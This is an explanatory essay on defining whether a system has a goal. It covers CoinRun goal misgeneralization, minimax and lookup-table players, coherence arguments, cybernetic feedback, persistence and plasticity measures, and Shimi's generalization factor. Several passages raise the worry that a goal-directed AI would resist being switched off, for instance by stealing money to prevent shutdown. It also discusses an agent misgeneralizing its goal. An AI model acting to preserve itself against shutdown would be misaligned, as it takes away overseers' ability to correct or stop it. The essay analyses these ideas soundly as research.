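# Defining goals by consistent pursuit under distribution shift

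## What it means for a system to have a goal

A goal, in the everyday sense, is an outcome that something acts to bring about. People ascribe goals to animals, firms, chess programs and occasionally thermostats, and they mostly agree about the easy cases. A dog running to its food bowl has a goal, but a ball rolling down a slope into the same bowl does not. The difference is harder to explain, since both end up at the bowl. One proposal is the generalization criterion, which says that a system has a goal if it keeps pursuing the same outcome when its circumstances change. If the bowl is moved, the dog runs to the new spot, while the ball rolls where it would have rolled anyway. A system that fails this test merely has a behaviour that happened to lead to the outcome in familiar circumstances.

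A "system" here means anything that might have a goal, such as an organism, a machine or a trained model. Whether a system has a goal has become a practical question for trained models, because engineers do not write goals into them by hand. Engineers choose what to reward during training and can watch what the model then does, but they have to work out from evidence whether it has acquired a goal, and which one.

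### A game agent and some terms

The recurring example in this literature comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent (a program that acts) to play it using reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a program to act in ways that earn more reward. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin, which ended the level, and nothing for anything else. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. Software generated the levels with varied terrain, so the agent could not succeed by memorizing a few sequences of key presses. It learned to cross the levels competently and reach the coin.

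We need a few terms to ask precisely whether this agent has the goal of getting the coin. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) describes an agent that interacts with an *environment* step by step. At each step it takes an action, such as a jump, and receives an observation, such as the picture on the screen. The actions and observations so far make up its *history*. Its *policy* is the rule that turns a history into the next action, or into probabilities for the possible next actions. A policy covers histories that have never come up as well as those that have, so it makes sense to ask what a system would do in a situation it has never been in.

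The *training distribution* is the range of situations in which the system learned its behaviour, together with how often each occurred. For the game agent, it includes varied terrain but only one arrangement of coin and wall. A *distribution shift* is a change to situations that were rare or absent in training, such as levels with the coin placed halfway along.

A *candidate goal* is an outcome that someone proposes the system is pursuing, stated so that an observer can check in each environment whether the system has achieved it. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand wall" are both candidate goals for the game agent. In the training levels, a run that achieves one also achieves the other, so watching more of these levels would not help an observer choose between them. That requires a level where the coin is somewhere else. When Langosco and colleagues built such levels, the agent generally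 ran past the coin to the far end.

### Two tic-tac-toe players

The game agent example is about *which* goal a system has. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018) used two imaginary tic-tac-toe programs to illustrate the separate question of whether a system has a goal at all.

One program uses the minimax algorithm. On its turn, it searches every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game and uses the rules to mark each finished game as a win, a draw or a loss. It then works backwards, assuming that the opponent always picks the move that is worst for the program, and plays the move with the best guaranteed result. The other program uses a lookup table that pairs every board position with a move. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds a cross or a nought, so the table needs at most 3⁹ = 19,683 entries. If the table contains exactly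 the moves that minimax would choose, the two programs play identically.

Suppose we now reverse the rule for winning, so that completing a line of three means defeat. The minimax player evaluates finished games by the new rule and still plays optimally. The table player makes the same moves as before and, in Shah's estimate, loses to anyone with a little sense. Only the minimax player looks as if it is trying to win, and nothing in their earlier games would have revealed this difference.

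Whether the minimax player appears to keep its goal depends on how the goal is worded. Both before and after the reversal, it tries to win under the current rules. An observer who considered only the goal "get three in a row", which the minimax player now avoids, would have to conclude that this player dropped its goal when the rules changed, while the table player kept pursuing it.

After the rule is reversed, though, the table player makes the same moves as a player who wants three in a row and does not care who wins. The reversal therefore counts against the claim that the table player is trying to win, but leaves open whether it is trying to line up three marks. Moving to a four-by-four board would settle that question, because the table has no entries for that board and the program would have no move to make, whereas a player who wanted three in a row would start looking for one. How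 much a single shift can establish depends on which candidate goals are being considered.

For Shah, saying that a system pursues a goal means that we can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by working out which behaviour would best achieve that goal. He applied this idea to a well-known worry about advanced AI, that a machine with almost any goal would resist being switched off, on the grounds that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". This is a prediction about a situation the machine has not yet met, so it is convincing only if the machine has a goal in a sense that carries over to new situations.

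No system keeps pursuing an outcome under every possible change. A sedated dog, for example, does not run to its bowl. The criterion must therefore specify a *family of shifts*, which is the set of changed situations in which the system is judged, along with any weights on them. Under this revised criterion, a system has a goal if it keeps pursuing the same outcome across a family of shifts.

### Why every behaviour maximizes some utility function

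Shah rejected a definition of goals based on decision theory because every system would satisfy it. The definition seems to let us infer a system's goal from what it already does, without observing it in new situations. Under this definition, a system has a goal whenever its behaviour maximizes expected utility for some *utility function*. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, higher for better, and an agent maximizes expected utility if it chooses the action whose outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by probability.

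AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* observes that whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. To construct one, let h₀ be the complete history of what the system did, and define U(h) = 1 if h is h₀ and U(h) = 0 for every other history. The system then achieved the highest possible utility. This construction works for the game agent, both tic-tac-toe players, a robot arm that twitches at random, and, if "did nothing" counts as a history, a stone.

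Knowing a system's entire policy, rather than just one history of its behavior, is still not enough to identify its goal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that, in any Markov decision process, rewards can be chosen to make any given policy optimal. A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of an environment, and apart from rewards it specifies the possible states, the actions, the probabilities of moving between states, the starting conditions and a discount on later rewards. One method is to assign a reward of −1 to every action the policy never takes in a given state and 0 to all other actions. The policy then always receives a total reward of 0, which is the highest possible. If it always takes the same action in the same state, any other policy that acts differently in a state it visits does worse.

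Leike and colleagues use a similar construction for another purpose. To show that a reward function for well-behaved agents exists, they describe one that rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history belongs to a chosen set of acceptable histories. Any system perfectly maximizes a reward function of this kind if the chosen set is instead the set of histories that the system's own policy produces.

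*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarizes Shah's reasoning in two premises: every behaviour maximizes some utility function, and some behaviours are not goal-directed. It follows that maximizing some utility function does not make behaviour goal-directed. The comment accepts this as technically sound. Its only objection is that the argument leaves out an important connection between consistent choice and goals.

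There seems to be good enough reason to keep the premise that some behaviours have no goal behind them, though one could still resist it. An essay from AI Impacts shows what resisting it might look like. A traveller who buys a return ticket pays an airline to end up where she started, but she hasn't been cheated, because she wanted the trip. The twitching robot might likewise have preferences about entire histories, and nothing in its behaviour rules this out. But anyone who says this of the robot has to say it of the stone too, and then "it has a goal" no longer distinguishes one thing from another or helps anyone predict what a thing will do.

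The same constructions also affect the generalization criterion, but in different ways. The function that gives 1 to h₀ is harmless. In a new level of the game h₀ cannot occur, so every available course of action scores 0 and the function yields no prediction about what the agent will do. The reward for sticking to the policy is more troublesome. A policy extends to new situations, and in every one of them the system will, trivially, do what its policy specifies. If "act according to this policy" were a permissible candidate goal, every system, including the table player, would pursue it under every shift and so pass the test.

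The remedy therefore requires restricting what may count as a candidate goal, as well as looking at new situations. Shah wanted to include something like human well-being and exclude both "follow this particular policy" and "pick actions that start with the letter A", but he conceded that he had no theory of where to draw the line. In the discussion below his essay, one reader suggested a partial answer: a goal must not depend on how the system or its designer represents things. This excludes the letter-A goal, because renaming the actions changes the agent's behavior even though what the actions do stays the same. The policy-following goal can be excluded by requiring that an observer be able to check success independently of the system's policy, since nobody can tell what would count as achieving that goal without first finding out what the system does. This requirement probably doesn't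 exclude every contrived goal, but it excludes the one that would have made the criterion empty.

### Behavioural and mechanistic accounts

The generalization criterion is a *behavioural account*, which defines having a goal by what a system does or would do. A *mechanistic account* instead defines it by what is inside the system, such as a search through possible actions together with a stored standard for ranking their results. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give a behavioural account. They call a model's behaviour consistent with a goal in a given setting if it can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well there, without further adjustment to the model. This requires no internal representation of the goal and no "desire" to pursue it. They took the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a thing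 by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. In his earlier essay, Shah argued against identifying goals with search. The letter-A agent may search through its options and still have nothing one would want to call a goal, while many people pursue goals although, as he put it, no goal is baked into their brains for choosing actions.

On a behavioural account, two systems with the same policy must receive the same verdict about whether they have a goal. A lookup table with an entry for every board under every set of rules would match the minimax player in every situation, so it too would have the goal of winning. A defender of mechanistic accounts will say that the goal belonged to whoever filled in the table. In the discussion below Shah's essay, one reader proposed that goal-directed behaviour goes into making even the ordinary table. The reply was that some goal must indeed have been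 used to pick those moves from all possible ones, but that it need not be internal to the program.

Behavioural accounts also face the suspicion that people attribute goals only to systems they don't understand. People once explained rain and wind by the will of gods, and stopped when they understood the weather. Shah noted that someone who says a system is best described as pursuing a goal may mean either that they know too little about it to offer a better description, or that the goal gives precise and accurate predictions in new situations. We learn much about the system itself only if they mean the second. Anyone can understand the minimax player by reading its code line by line, and its goal still lets them predict just as well that it will start avoiding three in a row once the rule changes.

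## Persistence and plasticity in biology and cybernetics

The idea that changed circumstances reveal a goal is decades older than trained game agents. In the 1940s engineers were building thermostats, speed governors and weapons that steered themselves, and it seemed natural to describe them in the terms biologists used for animals. A heat-seeking missile that follows a dodging aircraft behaves much like a falcon chasing a pigeon. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, traces how philosophers tried to explain what the two have in common using only the system's present behaviour and organization, without appealing to minds, designers' intentions or evolutionary history.

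### Negative feedback

An early answer came from wartime work on anti-aircraft guns. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, according to Pickering in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but the work led Wiener to think of purpose in terms of systems that reduce the difference between the current state and a target state. Wiener and Bigelow then wrote a short essay with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth that helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

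*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation in space or time to something else. The paper conceded that this definition was vague, but its examples help clarify it. A torpedo that homes in on a ship is heading for a final condition, whereas the hands of a clock are not, even though the clockmaker built the clock for a purpose.

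Rosenblueth and colleagues made the idea more precise with *negative feedback*, in which the remaining error controls what the system does next. A torpedo guided by the sound of a ship's engines turns left if the sound comes from the left, which reduces the error, and straightens out as it comes to point at the ship. If the ship moves, the error grows and the torpedo turns again. A snake striking at a frog, however, probably moves too fast for a signal to get from its eye to its muscles in time to correct the strike, so it aims once and makes no further adjustment. They still counted the strike as purposeful, but reserved "teleological" for behaviour controlled by negative feedback.

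An observer can tell these two cases apart from the outside, because if the target moves halfway through, the torpedo follows it, while the snake hits where the frog used to be. This is the same kind of test as moving the coin in CoinRun, except that the target moves during the run. The test fits the method that Rosenblueth and colleagues called behaviouristic, which relates an object's inputs to its outputs and ignores its internal structure. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) nevertheless classes their essay as a mechanistic account, because it defines goal-directed behaviour by the mechanism that produces it.

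Feedback does not guarantee success. A machine that corrects too hard overshoots one way and then the other, swinging more and more widely until it misses the target. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this to patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hands shake harder as a glass of water approaches their mouths. Feedback also seems too narrow to define goal-directed behavior in general. As the philosopher Israel Scheffler objected, people have searched for the philosopher's stone, which doesn't exist and so cannot send them any signals.

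### Definitions of plasticity and persistence

In a 1945 passage that Tugby quotes, the biologist E. S. Russell looked for a broader pattern of activity that continues towards its goal despite difficulties and involves "the use of alternative means towards the same end". This describes a falcon well, but it would be circular as a definition of having a goal, because it uses the words "goal" and "end". Several philosophers then tried to describe the same pattern without those words.

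Gerd Sommerhoff (1950) called his version *directive correlation*. Roughly, the system's actions and its surroundings together produce a certain outcome, and if the surroundings had been different, within limits, the system would have acted differently and the outcome would have been the same. R. B. Braithwaite (1953) defined the *variancy* of a piece of behaviour as the set of surrounding conditions under which it ends in a given outcome. The behaviour is plastic if the variancy has more than one member. A variancy resembles a family of shifts, but it contains only the conditions under which the system succeeds, while we choose a family of shifts as the conditions for judging the system, so a system could have a very large variancy and still fail in most of the situations an observer cares about.

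Ernest Nagel, writing in 1961 and again in the 1970s, required persistence as well as plasticity. Tugby defines a system as *plastic* with respect to an outcome if and only if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by alternative causal paths. Tugby defines it as *persistent* with respect to an outcome if and only if it makes compensatory changes that keep it on a causal path to the outcome whenever a disturbance within a certain range occurs inside or outside it. A *disturbance* is anything that would prevent the outcome if the system made no compensatory changes. None of these definitions mentions goals, so they could in principle explain what it is to have a goal.

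A falcon in a field is plastic with respect to catching prey because it gets to a nearby mouse from wherever it starts. It is persistent because it changes course when the mouse runs or a tree gets in the way.

A heating system with a thermostat set to 20 degrees brings a house to that temperature whether it starts at 12 degrees or 17. If someone opens a window, the room cools, the thermostat registers the drop and the heater runs for longer. On a very cold night with every window open, the heater may run continuously and still not reach 20 degrees. The phrase "within a certain range" allows for such cases, although choosing the range is itself a serious problem.

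Nagel's standard example was the water content of human blood, which the body keeps at about 90 per cent. The outcome here is a condition to maintain, and disturbances occur throughout the day. After someone drinks a litre of water, the kidneys excrete more water, and after heavy sweating they retain more. The process is plastic because it can restore the level from above or below, and persistent because it does so again each time the level drifts.

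A system is plastic or persistent only with respect to a specified outcome. In ordinary CoinRun levels, the game agent is equally plastic and persistent with respect to reaching the coin and reaching the wall. Moving the coin is a disturbance only with respect to reaching the coin, and the agent generally failed to compensate for it.

Biologists face the same problem. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that change their depth over the course of a day. Wright argued that experiments with artificial lights can show that the goal of this movement is to keep their light level constant, while its biological function is to keep their oxygen supply constant, because oxygen normally varies with sunlight. Okasha agrees that light is the main cue, but thinks the benefit is more likely to be something like avoiding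 predators. Wright's distinction still holds, because what a behaviour tracks can differ from the benefit that explains why it evolved, just as the game agent tracked the wall although its reward came from the coin.

### The marble in the bowl

Few people would say that a marble in a bowl has a goal, yet it is plastic with respect to reaching the bottom, because it ends up there wherever on the inside it is released. If someone flicks it up the side, it rolls back, which looks like persistence.

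One might object that persistence requires compensatory changes and that the marble makes none, because gravity and the shape of the bowl bring it to the bottom. But if the marble gets there without compensating, the flick was not a disturbance either, and a system that never meets a disturbance satisfies the definition of persistence trivially. A proper test needs something that would keep the marble from the bottom, such as a ridge of clay across its path. The marble stops at the ridge, whereas a falcon would fly around it. So the marble passes if the range of disturbances includes only flicks, but fails if it includes ridges.

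Nagel excluded the marble in another way. Following Sommerhoff, he added a third requirement, *orthogonality*, to rule out processes that simply result from physical law. Okasha calls this requirement "somewhat obscure", but the idea seems to be that a system has a goal only if it coordinates things that could have varied independently. The marble fails because the slope at any point on the side of the bowl fixes the force that pulls it back. A thermostat passes because a room can be cold while the heater is off, and the thermostat links the temperature to the heater.

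The independence requirement does not mention goals, so it isn't openly circular. But whether two things are independent depends on which changes we allow. While the thermostat is working, the room's temperature determines whether the heater is on, just as the marble's position determines the force on it. We can make the heater independent of the temperature only by imagining that someone cuts the wire. We can equally well imagine a bowl of a different shape, in which the force on the marble is different at the same position. Anyone who allows the first change but not the second needs a reason, and answering that the marble has no goal would beg the question.

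Physical law cannot be the reason, because thermostats obey it too. The biologist Ernst Mayr ran into a similar difficulty. He called a process "teleomatic" if natural law alone governs it, and "goal-directed" only if an evolved program, such as instructions in DNA, guides it. Nagel objected that applying this distinction consistently would exclude the workings of clocks, which Mayr wanted to include. Rosenblueth and colleagues had willingly excluded them.

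Lee and McShea's account of Nagel gives a more promising reason to exclude the marble, which is that it has no internal mechanism whose parts respond to one another. In a homing torpedo, by contrast, a change in the direction of the sound leads to a change in the rudder. This reason does not assume that the marble has no goal, but it concerns what is inside a system, so a definition that relied on it would no longer be purely behavioural. Much of the case for giving up a purely behavioural definition rests on the conviction that marbles have no goals. Okasha observes that Mayr and Nagel both treated such convictions as data for a definition to fit, and took it for granted that goal-directedness is an objective property.

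The taxonomy of Rosenblueth and colleagues also excludes the marble. In it, only *active* behaviour can be purposeful, so the object itself must supply the energy, and the marble gets its energy from whoever lifted or flicked it. But they also classed a bird's soaring flight as passive, because the bird controls energy that remains outside it. A falcon soaring in search of prey would therefore have no goal either.

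The least damaging response may be to accept the marble as a very weak case of having a goal. It reaches one outcome from many starting points, but flicks are almost the only disturbance it recovers from. Having a goal then becomes a matter of degree, which raises the question of how to measure it.

### Measuring the two properties

Lee and McShea set aside the search for necessary and sufficient conditions and devised a measure for each property. An observer who uses their measures must already have a candidate goal and know where it is. To measure persistence, the observer counts a system's moves. If N is the total number of moves, G is the number that bring the system closer to the goal, and R is the proportion that would do so if the system moved at random, then persistence is

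P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R).

A system that moves at random scores about 0, and one that always moves closer to the goal scores 1. R is 0.5 on an open line, where half of all random moves lead towards the goal, but it changes near boundaries. For example, a bacterium at the edge of a dish will tend to move towards the middle whether or not there is food there, and R corrects for this.

Lee and McShea measured plasticity by how much longer a system's path to its goal becomes as it starts farther away. Nagel had asked whether the system could reach its goal from various starting points, but that would not distinguish a system with a goal from a random walker, which in one or two dimensions will eventually reach any given point if nothing blocks it. Lee and McShea plotted path length against starting distance, fitted a straight line with slope S, and defined plasticity as Q = 1/S. A system that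 always takes the shortest path has a slope and a plasticity of 1. If each extra centimetre of starting distance adds four centimetres to the path, plasticity is 0.25.

Lee and McShea's first test used recordings of the bacterium *E. coli* in a narrow channel, where the concentration of a chemical that attracts it increased towards one end. These bacteria swim straight, then tumble and set off in a random direction, and their straight runs are longer when the concentration is increasing. Lee and McShea divided the channel into bands and compared each bacterium's position every half second. In most bands, about 52 per cent of moves went towards the higher concentration, giving a persistence of about 0.04. That is barely above chance, but with roughly 25,000 moves in each band it is unlikely to be a fluke. Plasticity was 0.71 when they drew a finishing line partway up the gradient, and 0.50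 when they drew it farther up.

In the second test, one person slid a finger along the grid lines of a metal plate to find a heat source hidden underneath. The person did this 40 times, always starting from the centre, with the source in different places. Between one and two grid units from the source, 89 of 136 moves (65 per cent) went closer to it. Given the grid and its edges, random moves would have gone closer 38 per cent of the time, so persistence was (0.65 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or about 0.44. Persistence was generally lower beyond about four units, the average distance at which the person began to feel the warmth. It did not drop to zero there, probably because the person could see the edges and steered away from them to cover new ground. Plasticity was only 0.18, because each extra unit of starting distance added more than five steps to the search.

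Lee and McShea concluded that goal-directedness comes in degrees, and the rise in persistence near the heat source supports this. They also concluded that persistence and plasticity are partly independent, because the bacteria scored low on persistence and high on plasticity, while the person did the reverse. The evidence for this second conclusion is weaker, because it relies on comparing two species whose tasks were very different, a comparison they themselves warn against.

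Another reason for caution is that persistence and plasticity are equal in a simple mathematical model. A walker on a line that takes steps of equal length, and moves towards its goal with probability p greater than one half, needs d/(2p − 1) steps on average to arrive from d steps away. The slope is then 1/(2p − 1), which makes plasticity 2p − 1, the same as persistence. If the bacteria moved like this, a persistence of 0.04 would mean an average path 25 times as long as the starting distance, but Lee and McShea found slopes of 1.4 and 2.0. Some of the gap probably arises because they could measure plasticity only for bacteria that reached the finishing line while under observation, which would favour those that happened to swim straight. They acknowledged that short paths were more likely to enter the data but doubted that this biased the slope. The two measures can also differ in principle,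 because someone who approaches a goal in fine zigzags may get closer with almost every move and still take a very long path.

These formulas would not exclude the marble. If the bowl were full of thick syrup, the marble would creep straight down the side and score 1 on both measures, much higher than the bacteria and the person. In an empty bowl, it would keep overshooting the bottom, so its persistence would be close to 0 while it was swinging. Lee and McShea can accept such results because they state that one cannot tell from the scores alone whether a system is goal-directed.

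### Optimizing systems

Writers on AI have recently restated the older definition in terms of dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how states change over time. In this version, an *optimizing system* tends to move from a wide set of starting states, its *basin of attraction*, into a much smaller *target set*, even if something perturbs it along the way. Mathematicians call such a target set an attractor.

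A computer program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess is an optimizing system. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it continues from the new number and reaches the same answer, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong result if disturbed this way. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimizing system, because nudging one usually changes where they all come to rest. Water in a sealed bottle is not one either. The water stays inside, but it does not get there from any wider set of states. For example, a spilled drop does not return.

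In this formulation, plasticity implies persistence against knocks that leave a system within its basin, provided that the system's next state depends only on its present state. A system knocked into another part of the basin then behaves as if it had started there. Plasticity does not imply persistence against changes to how the system moves, such as a clay ridge in the bowl or an injury to the falcon's wing, unless we count the shape of the bowl and the condition of the wing as parts of the state. We can then ask how many aspects of the system someone could change, and by how much, before it stopped reaching its target.

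The marble and its bowl qualify as an optimizing system that tolerates only a few kinds of change. Adding a robot whose task is to get the marble to the bottom would make the system tolerate many more, because the robot could lift the marble over a ridge. It would also make the system fragile in new ways, since cutting one wire might disable the robot. A small change to the robot's memory could make it carry the marble to the rim instead, just as reliably. Turning the dial on a thermostat likewise gives the heating system a new target without changing the rest of it. Without the robot, no comparably small change would send the marble somewhere else. Perhaps this difference is part of what Nagel was looking for, although it is only one of degree.

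One weakness of the definition is that the size of the basin relative to the target set depends on how we describe the states. Adding irrelevant variables that the system resets to zero at every step would enlarge the basin as much as we liked without enlarging the target set. Another weakness is that a metal bar whose temperature evens out from almost any initial pattern also seems to qualify, though we are no more inclined to attribute a goal to the bar than to the marble.

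An optimizing system also includes everything that takes part in the process. The tendency to end with a caught mouse belongs to the falcon, the mouse and the field together, and the definition does not require us to identify one part as its source. This makes the definition suitable for a growing tree, which has no obvious part that controls its growth. The definition is less helpful for deciding whether a particular trained model has a goal. To decide this for the game agent, we have to keep its policy fixed and vary the levels.

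## The generalization criterion for artificial agents

Keeping a policy fixed is much easier with a program than with an animal. Engineers can stop training the game agent and run copies of it through as many new levels as they want, without any copy learning from its failures. It is harder to say exactly what an agent must do in those levels to count as having a goal.

### The five parts of the criterion

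Under the generalization criterion, a system has a goal, relative to a family of distribution shifts, if the goal is admissible and the system meets a standard of success for it across the family. A complete statement of the criterion must specify the system, the candidate goal, the family of shifts, the standard of success, and which goals are admissible. People usually omit at least one of these, and the resulting problem depends on what they omit.

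Suppose the game agent runs past a coin halfway along a level, and its engineers respond by training it on such levels until it stops for the coin. The engineers and their software together pursued the coin throughout, but the policy that ran past it did not. So we have to specify which system we are testing and keep it unchanged while its circumstances vary.

We need a candidate goal before we can say whether the agent that ran past the coin kept pursuing the same outcome, because the answer is yes if the outcome is reaching the wall and no if it is reaching the coin. The goal must also be worded so that success is defined in every level of the family. "Reach the coin" is clear enough when the coin moves, but unclear in a level with two coins and impossible in a level with none. An observer who decides such cases only after watching the agent can choose whether it passes or fails.

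The criterion must specify a family of shifts. No system would meet it if it required consistent pursuit under every change, but if one change were enough, even the marble in the bowl would meet it, because the marble rolls back to the bottom after a flick.

The phrase "keeps pursuing" doesn't specify a standard of success, which is easy to overlook because the phrase sounds definite. AlphaGo, a program that beat some of the world's best human Go players, would lose consistently to AlphaZero, a stronger, later program. If pursuing a goal meant achieving it, AlphaGo would have the goal of winning when it played people but not when it played AlphaZero. That seems wrong, since a weak player can try as hard to win as a strong one. A standard can also be too lenient. Even an agent that presses buttons at random achieves the goal of being somewhere in the level, so the standard should account for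 what random action would achieve.

The last part, the limit on admissible goals, has to exclude goals such as following one's own policy. Requiring goals to concern outcomes in the world rather than the system's own actions is not enough to exclude them. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* states the utility function that every object trivially maximizes in terms of the consequences of the object's behaviour, and those consequences are outcomes in the world.

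### Predicting behaviour and achieving outcomes

The best-known version of the criterion in writing on AI comes from Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, in which an observer predicts a system's behaviour in new circumstances from what would best achieve its goal. Shah describes the family of shifts only as "new circumstances", and he could not say where to draw the line on which goals count. His standard of success is fairly specific, however, because it requires the observer's predictions to be right even if the system fails to achieve its goal.

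Prediction and achievement often go together, but either can occur without the other. Someone playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, a former world champion, can be nearly certain that Carlsen will win without being able to predict his moves. Conversely, a person who wants something sweet might bite into an unfamiliar fruit and find it bitter. Someone who knew her goal could have predicted the bite, even though it did not get her what she wanted. Similarly, when AlphaGo loses to AlphaZero, the goal of winning still helps explain AlphaGo's moves.

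The better standard depends on what the observer wants to know. An observer worried that a machine would resist being switched off wants to know what it would attempt, so prediction is the natural standard. Someone deciding whether to rely on the game agent to collect coins cares more about how many it would collect.

Predicting behaviour from a goal also requires assumptions about what the system believes, and an observer can defend almost any hypothesis about the goal by adjusting those assumptions. If the game agent believed that coins are always beside walls, the goal of reaching the coin would correctly predict that it runs to the wall. This is a strange belief to ascribe to an agent that has just passed a coin in plain view, but Shah's formulation does not rule it out. The observer should therefore determine what the system can detect and remember before predicting what it will do.

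Another difficulty is the word "best". AlphaGo does not play Go optimally, and as far as anyone knows, neither does any other existing program. Optimal play might rely on subtle tricks that no merely good player would find, in which case optimal moves would be poor predictors of AlphaGo's. It seems more reasonable to ask what a fairly able system with that goal would do, although this criterion is less precise because someone has to specify how able the system must be.

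*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* proposes a related change, asking whether modelling a system as a maximizer is a good idea and not merely whether it is possible. Modelling a randomly twitching robot this way is possible but pointless, because the utility function would have to specify every twitch and would take about as much work to write down as a list of the twitches. For the minimax program in tic-tac-toe, "it is trying to win" is a short description that covers a large number of positions. The comment accepts that this makes goal-directedness partly relative to the observer, since it concludes only that such a system's behaviour will seem goal-directed "at least to you". An observer with unlimited computing power might never find it useful to mention goals.

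Shah's version implies that a system that behaves erratically in new situations is less goal-directed than one that keeps pursuing the same goal. Some writers also associate less goal-directedness with more safety, by which they mean a lower risk that a machine will do things like steal money to prevent its owner from switching it off. Arguments that a machine would do such things rely on its having a goal. An erratic machine can still be dangerous in other ways, such as a self-driving car that mistakes pedestrians for part of the road.

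Other writers use generalization only to test a proposed definition of goal-directedness. Systems that are more goal-directed under the definition should generalize better. This test usually appears alongside four others. The definition should restrict what counts as a goal. The more goal-directed a system is, the better explanations in terms of goals should predict its behaviour compared with mechanical ones. A more goal-directed system should also consider consequences further ahead, and it should move towards its goal more efficiently, although it needs only a minimal ability to reach it. The test about distant consequences comes mostly from people who worry about advanced AI, and few biologists would consider a falcon less goal-directed because its chase lasts only a minute.

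This use of generalization is weaker than Shah's because it works in only one direction. We would have reason to doubt a definition that ranked the game agent as more goal-directed after a change that left it unable to cope with unfamiliar levels. But good generalization does not establish that a system has a goal. A pocket calculator correctly multiplies numbers that nobody has entered before, and few people would say it is trying to find the product. The test also requires a way to measure generalization.

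### Shimi's generalization factor

In 2021 Adam Shimi, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a formula for this. He assumed a finite set of environments and an observer who could find out what the system would do from any starting state in any of them. He defined a goal as a function that takes an environment and returns the set of states that count as success there. For example, the goal "reach the coin" returns the states in which the character is touching the coin, wherever the coin is.

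The *generalization factor* of a goal g for a given system is

gen(g) = max(0, average over environments E of [r(E) − t(E)]).

The term r(E) is the system's success rate in environment E. It is the fraction of starting states from which the system reaches the goal, counting only those from which the goal is reachable at all. If someone sealed the coin inside a block of stone, the level would have no such starting states, and it would be unfair to hold it against the agent. (The formula would then divide by zero, so in practice one would leave that level out.)

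The term t(E) corrects for goals that are too easy. Shimi defined it as 1/m, where m is the number of steps a system acting at random would take before its probability of being in a goal state exceeded some threshold. The correction is 0.5 for a goal with m = 2 and 0.001 for a goal with m = 1,000. If every state is a goal state, then m = 1 (counting the starting moment as step 1), so the correction is 1 and the goal scores 0 even though the system always achieves it.

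Subtracting the probability that random action ever reaches the goal can fail to distinguish difficult goals from easy ones in a small environment. A system that wanders at random for long enough will often reach every state there, so the probability would be 1 for both kinds of goal. Measuring time avoids this problem but requires a threshold, and Shimi said that he did not yet know how to choose or justify one.

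Finally, taking the maximum with 0 keeps the score from being negative when a system rarely reaches a goal that random action reaches quickly.

Suppose we apply the formula to four levels of the game, each with one starting position. The coin is beside the right-hand wall in three of them and halfway along in the fourth, where the agent jumps over it and carries on to the wall. We set the correction to 0.1 for both goals in every level. This figure is invented and much too high for a real level, since it would mean that random button presses got the character to the goal in ten steps.

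| Candidate goal | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average success | Less correction of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Reach the wall | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The wall scores higher than the coin, as it should, but the coin's score is not low. Shimi suggested that if one goal generalizes far better than any other, with roughly twice the score of the runner-up, we should treat it as the system's goal, and that otherwise the system has no clear representative goal. Here the wall's score is only about 1.4 times the coin's, so by this rule the agent has no clear goal. If the coin were away from the wall in two of the four levels, the wall would score 0.9 and the coin 0.4, and the wall would qualify.

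The formula measures achievement, not prediction, so a system that tries hard and fails scores badly. To address this, Shimi gave each goal additional scores. One, the *efficiency factor*, compares the number of steps the system takes to reach the goal with the number an optimal policy would take. Another, the *explainability factor*, is closer to Shah's idea. It compares the system's actions with those favoured by a policy trained through reinforcement learning to reach the goal. That policy need not be optimal, but it must do several times better than random action. Shimi did not know how many times better to require, which is another form of the problem of how much ability is enough.

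### Which goals the formula allows

Shimi also required the goal's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that computes it, to be less than the policy's. He wanted to exclude goals of the form "end up wherever this system ends up". A program for such a goal could simulate the policy in each environment and report where the system finished, but it would then have to contain the policy and so would generally be at least as long.

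This handles the contrived utility functions better than a ban on goals about actions would, because it does not depend on whether the goal concerns actions or outcomes. It also correctly allows "reach the wall" as a goal for the game agent. This agent does end up at the wall, but we can say where the wall is without simulating anything.

The limit works less well for very simple systems. In levels with no obstacles, an agent that only holds down the button that moves right will always reach the wall. But its policy takes only a few words to state, and a program that picked out the states beside the wall in each level would probably be longer, so reaching the wall would not be an admissible goal for the agent. Perhaps this is the right result, since holding down a button is about as unimpressive as rolling down a bowl. A thermostat's policy is nearly as simple, though, and people are more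 willing to say that a thermostat has a goal.

Kolmogorov complexity is also hard to use in practice. No general procedure can compute it, and its exact value depends on the programming language, which matters when the goal and the policy are of similar length. The first problem did not trouble Shimi, because he wanted to know which facts about a system's complete behaviour would matter if they were available, and left how to estimate them for later.

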